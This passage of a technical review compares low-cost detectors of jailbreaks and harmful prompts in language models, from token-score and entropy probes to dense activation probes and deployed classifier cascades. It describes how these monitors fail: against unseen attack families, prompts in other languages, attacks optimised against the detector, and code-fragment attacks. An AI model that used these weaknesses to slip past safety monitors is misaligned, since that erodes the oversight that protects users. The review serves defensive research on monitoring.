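Confidence also does not depend on which token is most likely. In *SDialog*, Llama 3 8B assigns a probability near 1 to "I" when it refuses plainly harmful requests, and the method would count this as a sign of a safe prompt. This does little harm if the model then refuses, but it makes the method unsuitable as a general toxicity filter.

### Entropy along the prompt

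Nikolenko and colleagues leave the reply aside and read the prompt itself. At each prompt token they apply the logit lens to a middle layer and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The features describe how entropy changes from the start of the prompt to the end. Monotonicity is the share of steps between consecutive positions that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Kendall's τ compares the entropies at every pair of positions and is the share of pairs that rise minus the share that fall. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. One of the ten pairs rises and nine fall, so Kendall's τ is −0.8.

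Each feature can serve as a score without trained weights, but labelled data is still needed to determine whether high or low values indicate a harmful prompt. Entropy tends to fall over the course of harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and to rise in Gemma 7B. At about 69% of the way through the network, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama, 0.941 on Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. The AUROC for Kendall's τ varied less between models, staying between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three. Nikolenko and colleagues set no threshold and give no false positive rate.

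The paper calls the task jailbreak detection, but its harmful prompts come from three benchmarks of harmful requests, and it did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma models are base versions without safety training, so the signal in their output scores can't be a suppressed refusal.

High AUROCs in early layers suggest that the harmful and benign datasets differ in something simple, such as length or phrasing, and the scores may reflect that difference rather than harmful intent. On Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32. The highest entropy in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, before the model has done much processing. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with length and vocabulary baselines to future work.

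### Asking the model for a grade

*SelfGrader* avoids the suppressed refusal by asking a different question. It puts the user's prompt inside a request to grade how malicious it is from 0 to 100, with graded examples, and reads the probabilities of the 101 number tokens. A second request asks how benign the prompt is. The final score averages the two views:

s = ½ Σ_v v p_v(malicious) + ½ (100 − Σ_v v p_v(benign))

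If the average grades are 70 for malicious and 20 for benign, the score is 75, and a score above 50 counts as an attack. Each number token has a fixed weight equal to its value, so this method is nearly a vocabulary-space probe. It differs from one because it uses probabilities and keeps only the 20 most likely numbers.

On Llama 3 8B, the detector let through an average of 2.5% of attack prompts across six kinds of attack, with a false positive rate of 1.9% on benign instructions, mathematics, code and harmless prompts that sound harmful. It did worst on harmful requests translated into other languages, letting through 12%. Removing the graded examples from the grading prompts raised the share of attacks let through to 70%, and removing the question about benignness raised the false positive rate to 29%.

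### Attacks missing from the training set

A detector can fail completely on an attack unlike those it was trained on. Candogan and colleagues trained Single-Pass Detection on some categories of attack against Vicuna and tested it on others. Each column is a training set.

| Tested on | Optimised suffixes | Genetic algorithm | Model-written rewrites | Suffixes and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
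| Optimised suffixes | 98% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| A second optimised attack | 71% | under 3% | 46% | 92% |
| Genetic-algorithm prompts | 0% | 99% | 13% | 2% |
| Model-written rewrites | 5% | 0% | 83% | 71% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 36% | under 3% | 84% | 68% |

Detection transfers between attacks in the same family, such as from one kind of rewrite to another, but rarely between families. The radial kernel may partly explain this. If a new attack lies far from every stored example, all the exponentials are close to zero and the score is close to b, so every such prompt gets the same label. A linear probe has no such default score, but nobody has run the same test on one that uses token scores, so it is unclear whether it would transfer better.

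Candogan and colleagues point out that retraining takes seconds, but an operator must first learn of the new attack. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of delay with a detector that reads the prompt's text. Trained on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This works when attacks change gradually, but a detector that catches none of a new family of attacks would label them all benign and then train on those wrong labels.

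One variant of Free Jailbreak Detection did improve on a type of jailbreak absent from its training data. Chen and colleagues replaced the written instruction with vectors trained to make the first-token distribution more concentrated on one token for benign prompts and more uniform for jailbreaks. They trained the vectors on optimised suffixes and genetic-algorithm prompts, then tested them on ciphers. AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.931 on Vicuna 7B and from 0.830 to 0.883 on Guanaco 7B.

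Switching language can defeat a detector with a fixed word list. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a score based on English refusal words no longer covered harmful requests when they were in Chinese. A vocabulary-free signal in the same paper still worked on Chinese jailbreaks, but it had nothing to detect in direct requests without a jailbreak.

Attackers who know about the detector are a harder test, and results differ between detectors. When Chen and colleagues optimised an attack against both Vicuna 7B and their detector, the AUROC fell to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. Attacks optimised this way on other models and transferred to Vicuna were still easy to detect, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. Candogan and colleagues tried to produce attacks on Llama 2 whose scores resembled the average for benign prompts, but none succeeded within 500 steps.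 They did not target the classifier itself, which an attacker might fool without matching that average. A random search for suffixes that would make *SelfGrader* approve harmful requests found none.

### Benign prompts that resemble attacks

A detector can also classify a prompt by its style rather than its intent. The entropy method is the clearest case. Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary benign prompts with the benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which cover sensitive topics and are phrased much like harmful requests. One is a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

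| Benign prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two classes. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to 0.5, and these values are below that. Against one of the harmful benchmarks, Llama's AUROC was 0.09, so the benign prompt looked more harmful in 91% of pairs. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful, and that it can only compare prompts with a chosen benign set.

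Single-Pass Detection has a similar weakness on Vicuna, where it flagged 67.6% of benign coding prompts when its training set contained none. Adding 200 examples lowered the rate to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without them. Responses to coding prompts may open in unusual ways, producing scores that resemble those disturbed by an attack, and the two sets of scores seem to differ less in a model with weaker safety training.

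An affirmative opening does not by itself trigger the detector. Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to begin its answers to benign questions with the kind of affirmative phrase that many attacks try to elicit. It did so 96.5% of the time, and the false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The instruction made the model more certain of its first words, the opposite of the attacks' effect.

### When a provider shows only five tokens

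For the GPT models that Candogan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's interface gave the scores of only the five most likely tokens at each position. They adapted their detector by reading 25 positions instead of five, which gives 125 features, and by computing probabilities among only the five visible tokens. The open models, whose full scores are available, show how much detection performance is lost under this restriction.

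| Model | Access | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Top 50 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Top 5 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | Top 50 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | Top 5 | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Top 5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | Top 5 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Top 5 | 91.2% | 13.3% |

Detection rates differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On GPT-3.5, the detector caught 98% of genetic-algorithm prompts and 71% of optimised suffixes. On GPT-4, it caught all 25 genetic-algorithm prompts and nine of the 15 optimised suffixes, but these samples are so small that a few prompts could change the rates considerably. The detector also reads 25 output positions, so a service must hold back the first 25 tokens of a reply to block a harmful answer before the user sees any of it.

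Free Jailbreak Detection needs less access, since the most likely token is always among the five whose scores are visible. Chen and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 on ChatGPT-3.5 for attacks they had developed on other models. However, exact temperature scaling requires every token's score, because the softmax denominator sums over the whole vocabulary.

A true vocabulary-space probe loses far more when the output is limited to the top k tokens. If "Sorry" has a probability of 3% and ranks eighth, its score is missing from the output, and MULI relies on small changes in the scores of such unlikely tokens. The low rank of the logits does not help, because reconstructing the missing scores takes about d known ones, which is thousands for these models. Park and colleagues state that ordinary top-k output is insufficient even for their short lists of refusal and compliance words. A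 provider would have to return the log-probabilities of those tokens on request, or run the probe itself.

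## Accuracy and cost compared with dense probes

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can attach a linear probe to its hidden activations as easily as to its token scores. At the last prompt token, both kinds of probe can express the same classifiers, so a difference in accuracy must come from how training picks the weights or from other differences between the experiments, and published comparisons have many of these.

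### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison requires the same model, training examples and prompt for both probes. Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model about the task before reading its activations makes probes more accurate on moderation and sentiment data. If only the dense probe's prompt included such a question, the question's effect on accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the activations.

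A dense probe can also draw on the whole prompt, whereas a first-token score depends only on the activation at the last prompt token. Tyagi and Heimersheim test dense probes on the last token alone, the average over tokens, the largest value of each coordinate, and a softmax-weighted average. The choice can change the result. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, sparse-autoencoder probes that pooled all tokens seemed to have an advantage over dense probes. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the advantage shrank once the dense probes could also weight tokens by attention.

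Each probe also needs its own search for a good penalty. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) predicts whether a request requires a tool, using 900 training prompts and 2,250 test prompts for both probes. The AUROC was 0.934 for a sparse probe with 151 non-zero inputs and 0.880 for a dense probe with 94,720 inputs. The dense probe scored 0.9998 on its own training prompts, so it had practically memorised them, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. The sparse probe also read neurons rather than the activations between layers, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

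A text-only baseline shows how hard the task is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains logistic regressions on word counts and on short character sequences, using the same data splits as its probes. If such a classifier is nearly as accurate as the probes, the label can be predicted largely from the wording, and the dataset is of little use for distinguishing good features from mediocre ones.

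With these conditions fixed, four comparisons would separate the effects that published results mix together:

| Baseline probe | Changed probe | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, final activation, last prompt token | L2 penalty, all raw logits | Using token scores as features |
| L2 penalty, all raw logits | L1 penalty, 20 tokens | Restricting the probe to a short word list |
| Dense, final activation, last prompt token | Dense, best middle layer, same token | Choosing another layer |
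| Dense, best middle layer, last prompt token | Dense, same layer, all prompt tokens | Reading more of the prompt |

No published study appears to make all four comparisons on sentiment and jailbreak data, or to report a sparse token probe's accuracy and number of non-zero weights alongside those of a dense probe trained on the same examples.

### One classifier on activations and on token probabilities

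The closest to a matched test is *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024). Its method, Hidden Calibration, averages the final activations of the training prompts in each class and gives a new prompt the label of the nearest average. With two classes and averages c₊ and c₋, it picks the positive class if

(c₊ − c₋) · h > ½ (‖c₊‖² − ‖c₋‖²)

which makes it a dense linear probe. The paper's control does the same calculation on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Each token's weight is then its average probability in the positive class minus its average in the negative class. A token that averages 3% after good reviews and 1% after bad ones gets a weight of 0.02.

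Both versions used 16 training examples per class and the same prompts, which included worked examples. The activations gave better results on all six models, averaged over ten datasets. Hidden Calibration's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) was roughly 20% higher than the strongest alternative's.

Both classifiers use the same model, prompt, position, layer and data, and neither has a penalty to tune. But Hu and colleagues found with MULI that probabilities are poor features for a linear probe, so the result is weak evidence about probes on logits.

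The paper also correctly argues that the output scores cannot contain more information about the input than the activation that produced them. However, raw logits contain almost as much as the activation does.

Even on raw logits, however, the same calculation would produce a different classifier. The class averages in logit space are W_U c₊ and W_U c₋, so the direction in activation space becomes

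u = W_Uᵀ W_U (c₊ − c₋)

instead of c₊ − c₋. Take the three-word model with the rows "good" = (1, 0), "bad" = (−1, 0) and "The" = (0, 1). Two words lie along the first axis and one along the second, so W_Uᵀ W_U doubles the first coordinate. If the averages differ by (1, 1), the activation version uses the direction (1, 1) and the logit version uses (2, 1). Nearest-average classification on logits gives extra weight to directions along which many token rows vary, which may help or hurt depending on the task.

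The paper makes a stronger case against fixed label words. It projects the activations onto the direction that separates the label words, draws a smooth density curve for each class, and measures the area the two curves share. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half that area, so an overlap of 0.4 means at least 20% errors wherever the threshold is set. The overlap for label words stayed high regardless of how many worked examples the prompt contained, while the overlap for Hidden Calibration shrank as examples were added.

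Fixed words do better when the concept is refusal. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a score based on lists of compliance and refusal words agreed with a refusal direction in the hidden activations for most combinations of model and attack, although one model was an exception. Refusals use a small set of stock phrases, but most classes do not.

### MULI and hidden-activation probes on five datasets

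*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* compares MULI with probes on hidden activations for both safety and sentiment. Its own probes read every prompt token at all 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, along with the input embeddings, which gives 29 vectors of 3,072 numbers to combine. Three versions differ in how they combine vectors, both within a layer and across layers:

- Direct pooling takes the average or the maximum of each coordinate.
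- Scoring attention gives each vector x a score of tanh(w · x), turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average.
- Multi-head self-attention mixes information between the vectors through 96-dimensional projections before pooling them.

The table gives F1 scores for the two safety datasets and accuracy for the other three. Some probes need more weights for Emotion because it has six classes.

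| Probe | Trained weights | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 130,000 to 770,000 | 77.8% | 83.8% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 64.1% |
| Direct pooling | 3,000 to 18,000 | 73.5% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 69.2% |
| Scoring attention | About 100,000 | 80.5% | 86.0% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 84.6% |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 87.7% |

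The attention probes beat MULI on all five datasets. The paper attributes this to signals spread over layers and tokens, and also suggests that hidden states carry a richer signal than logits. The results support the first explanation much better.

Direct pooling beat MULI by eight points on IMDB and five on Emotion, but lost by four points on ToxicChat and by about one point on WildGuardMix and SST-2. These mixed results suggest that activations are not simply better features than token scores. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so a probe that averages over the whole text may pick up opinions that have little influence on the first word of a reply. On Emotion, MULI had to fit about 770,000 weights to 8,000 examples, so overfitting may also have contributed to the gap.

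Direct pooling and scoring attention use the same activations and differ only in how they weight them. Learned weighting added 7.0 points on ToxicChat, 3.1 on WildGuardMix, 2.1 on SST-2, 1.0 on IMDB and 15.4 on Emotion. This gain comes from selecting tokens and layers and doesn't depend on the vocabulary. The selection is fairly mild because tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no vector can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a single token can have at most 7% of the total weight, compared with 1% under plain averaging.

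The paper does not include a linear probe on the final activation at the last prompt token. Only this probe, which has just 3,072 weights, would isolate the effect of using the activation instead of the vocabulary logits. If it matched MULI, the attention probes' entire advantage would come from reading more layers and tokens or from their nonlinear steps.

Other experiments suggest that a probe's accuracy depends on both the layers and the tokens it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of layers that a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 could read. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. *Before the Last Token* tested probes on the final prompt token of three chat models. The probes, trained on plain harmful and benign requests,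 caught most plain harmful requests but missed many jailbreaks that left detectable evidence at earlier tokens. A first-token vocabulary probe reads the same position and would probably miss some of the same attacks.

Tuning effort was also unequal. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* tried about 100 configurations per dataset for its own probes and describes no similar search for MULI. On ToxicChat, the AUPRC of the pooling and scoring-attention probes ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 over the search, mainly because of the learning rate. A poorly chosen learning rate could have lowered MULI's score by far more than the few points that separate the probes.

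The choice of language model can also change the ranking. In the table, MULI has an AUPRC of 82.9% on ToxicChat, compared with 89.8% for the self-attention probe, but it is hard to tell which model produced MULI's result. Hu and colleagues reported 91.3% for MULI on Llama 2 7B, about the same as the 91.5% that the self-attention probe reached on its best model, GPT-OSS-20B. The test sets differ slightly because the later paper kept only prompts with human labels. The ToxicChat results are therefore too weak to show that dense probes are more accurate. The WildGuardMix and sentiment comparisons are better evidence because all four probes used Llama 3.2 3B.

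Extra capacity also helped on unfamiliar data. When trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, direct pooling had an F1 of 53.3%, scoring attention 64.8% and self-attention 72.9%. The study did not include MULI in this test, but Hu and colleagues' MULI reached an AUPRC of 79.6% on ToxicChat after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, close to the self-attention probe's 79.8%. The two AUPRC figures come from different models and training data, but they provide no evidence that token scores transfer worse than dense probes.

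### First-token logits for questions about images

Zhao and colleagues tested linear probes on jailbreaks that combine text with an image. Their main model, LLaVA 7B, answers questions about pictures and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They trained on 130 jailbreaks, 90 harmless questions in the same format and 1,000 ordinary questions from LLaVA's own training set. On the remaining 1,550 jailbreaks and 1,710 harmless questions, a logistic regression on the first-token logits had an AUROC of 0.970.

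The probe's accuracy depended on its learned weights. Zhao and colleagues also asked LLaVA whether answering would generate harmful content, and used the logit of a fixed answer word as the score. This score had an AUROC of 0.440, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on all the logits for the same question reached 0.967.

They then trained a probe on the hidden activations of each layer. After about ten layers, these probes did as well as those trained on the first-token logits or better, except in the last few layers, where they did slightly worse. The logits are a linear function of the final activation, so this difference can't be due to information that the logits contain and the final activation lacks.

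The last layers' slightly lower accuracy is likely due to token position. Zhao and colleagues read the activations after the model had generated its first token, when the final activation produces the logits for the second token. They had already found that classification is less accurate with logits for later tokens than with those for the first. The middle layers' activations matched the accuracy of the first-token logits even though they were also read one token late, so they might do better if read one token earlier.

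The dataset also makes the task easier than it looks. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes on embeddings from CLIP, which matches images with captions and supplies LLaVA's image encoder. Besides jailbreaks, they tested questions that the image lacks the detail to answer, and deceptive questions, such as one that mentions three dogs when the picture shows two. The table shows the AUROC for each task.

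| Features | Unanswerable questions | Jailbreaks | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA first-token logits | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| CLIP, text and image | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.912 |
| CLIP, text only | 0.716 | 0.958 | 0.921 |
| CLIP, image only | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.498 |

CLIP's embedding of the text alone detects jailbreaks almost as well as LLaVA's logits. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack prompts often contain phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", which the harmless prompts lack. The text alone also detects deceptive questions with an AUROC of 0.921, even though recognising them should require the picture, so their wording must differ from that of normal questions.

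The probe on LLaVA's logits still outperforms the text-only probe, wrongly ranking a random pair of one jailbreak and one harmless question 3.0% of the time, compared with 4.2%. For deceptive questions, the error rates are 2.8% and 7.9%. But because the text-only baseline already makes so few errors, small differences between layers are weak evidence about where a model represents harm. The jailbreak results also don't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that most of the knowledge in the logits comes from CLIP, since LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, and the image embeddings are much less informative than the text.

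One result from the same study suggests that information is lost before the output. Zhao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the first-token logits to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 16 training images per category. Its accuracy was 67.6% for LLaVA and 73.7% for InstructBLIP, another model of this kind, compared with 57.1% and 55.1% for the models' written answers. CLIP on its own reached 76.2% without any training images.

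### Operations, memory and delay

A dense probe on one activation with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations. Multiplying the same activation by the unembedding matrix of Llama 2 7B takes

2 × 32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 262 million operations

or about 32,000 times as many. For Llama 3 8B, with its larger vocabulary, the figure is about 1.05 billion.

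This comparison greatly overstates the extra compute that vocabulary-space probes usually need, because the model computes the first-token logits anyway. For raw logits, an operator can also fold the weights into one direction, u = W_Uᵀ w, so that the probe needs the same compute as a dense probe.

| Probe on Llama 2 7B | Extra operations per prompt |
|---|---|
| Dense probe on one activation | 8,192 |
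| 20 raw logits from the normal forward pass | 40 |
| All 32,000 raw logits from the normal forward pass | 64,000 |
| All raw logits, with the weights folded into one direction | 8,192 |
| All J-lens scores at one middle layer | 296 million |
| J-lens scores without the rescaling step, folded into one direction | 8,192 |

All these numbers are small compared with the model's own computation. A common estimate is two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 14 billion per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 2.8 trillion for a 200-token prompt. Even a dense probe adds very little computation to this, so there is little reason to choose a sparse one for efficiency.

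Folding works only when the score is linear in the activation. MULI's log-odds depend on the softmax, so the detector needs all the logits, plus several further operations for each token. If a server speeds up generation by skipping part of the unembedding matrix, MULI would have to compute the missing logits, while a folded probe would be unaffected. Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy features need a full set of token scores at every prompt position, but a model normally computes these scores only at the last one. The extra projections add about 2% to the computation for Llama 2 7B, which is modest but far more than a linear probe adds.

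The practical difference is larger during training. To fit a probe repeatedly, researchers usually store the features of every training prompt. At four bytes per number, the activations for ToxicChat's 5,082 training prompts take up 83 megabytes with Llama 2 7B, and the logits take up 650 megabytes. With Gemma 4 E4B, which has 262,144 tokens and a width of 2,560, the activations take up 52 megabytes and the logits 5.3 gigabytes. Someone who wants a word list could store the activations and recompute the logits from them in batches.

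Operation counts also leave out the time that software spends collecting and moving data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* measured the delay on 2,000 ToxicChat prompts, processed one at a time, with a single token generated for each:

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With direct pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring attention | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
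| With multi-head self-attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| After ToxicChat-T5-Large | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After WildGuard | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

Direct pooling adds 12% to the time, although for a 500-token prompt it needs only about 45 million additions, compared with about 3 trillion operations in the model. Most of the delay must come from gathering every layer's activations, which a first-token probe avoids. The study did not time MULI.

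In normal use the percentages would be much lower, because a reply has many tokens and these probes run only once per prompt. The fairer comparison is with separate guard models, which add 62 to 97 milliseconds. An operator could avoid some of that delay by running a guard at the same time as the main model, but would still need memory for the guard.

### Dense probes in production

Most recent work on low-compute safety monitoring uses hidden activations rather than token scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes on a model's activations perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Retraining the model's last layer as a detector did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*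 combines probes from several layers into a detector with fewer than 5 million parameters. This detector outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B on seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the most detailed account of a system built for deployment. It describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's linear probe reads the activations of all layers at every token of the prompt and reply. In a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

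A probe that runs during the reply has a training problem that first-token probes do not. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but the opening of a harmful conversation may be harmless. If training pushed the score up at every token, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, call the average z̄_t, and weight the training cost at each position by

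exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

with τ = 1. For averages of −4, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The probe can score the first two positions as harmless at almost no cost, as long as it recognises the harmful part. In a harmless conversation, the same formula concentrates the cost on the position that looks most suspicious, which discourages false alarms. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

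At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two detectors tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers.

The final system uses the probe to screen all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to the Haiku classifier, then combines both scores. The table compares it with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

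| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well measured, but the improvement in robustness is uncertain. The last row is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the row above it on five in 569,000. At the older system's rate, testers would be expected to find fewer than two in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement.

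The probe is a first stage and does not make the final decision alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it escalated 5.5% of conversations, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated. A first stage can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few attacks. MULI fits this pattern on ToxicChat, where it catches 98% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 10%, but nobody seems to have tested a vocabulary-space probe as a first stage or on these attacks.

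A first-token probe would also run too early to catch some attacks. In one type, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a block of code and asks the model to assemble and answer it. Each piece looks harmless on its own, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable only once the model starts assembling the question in its reply.
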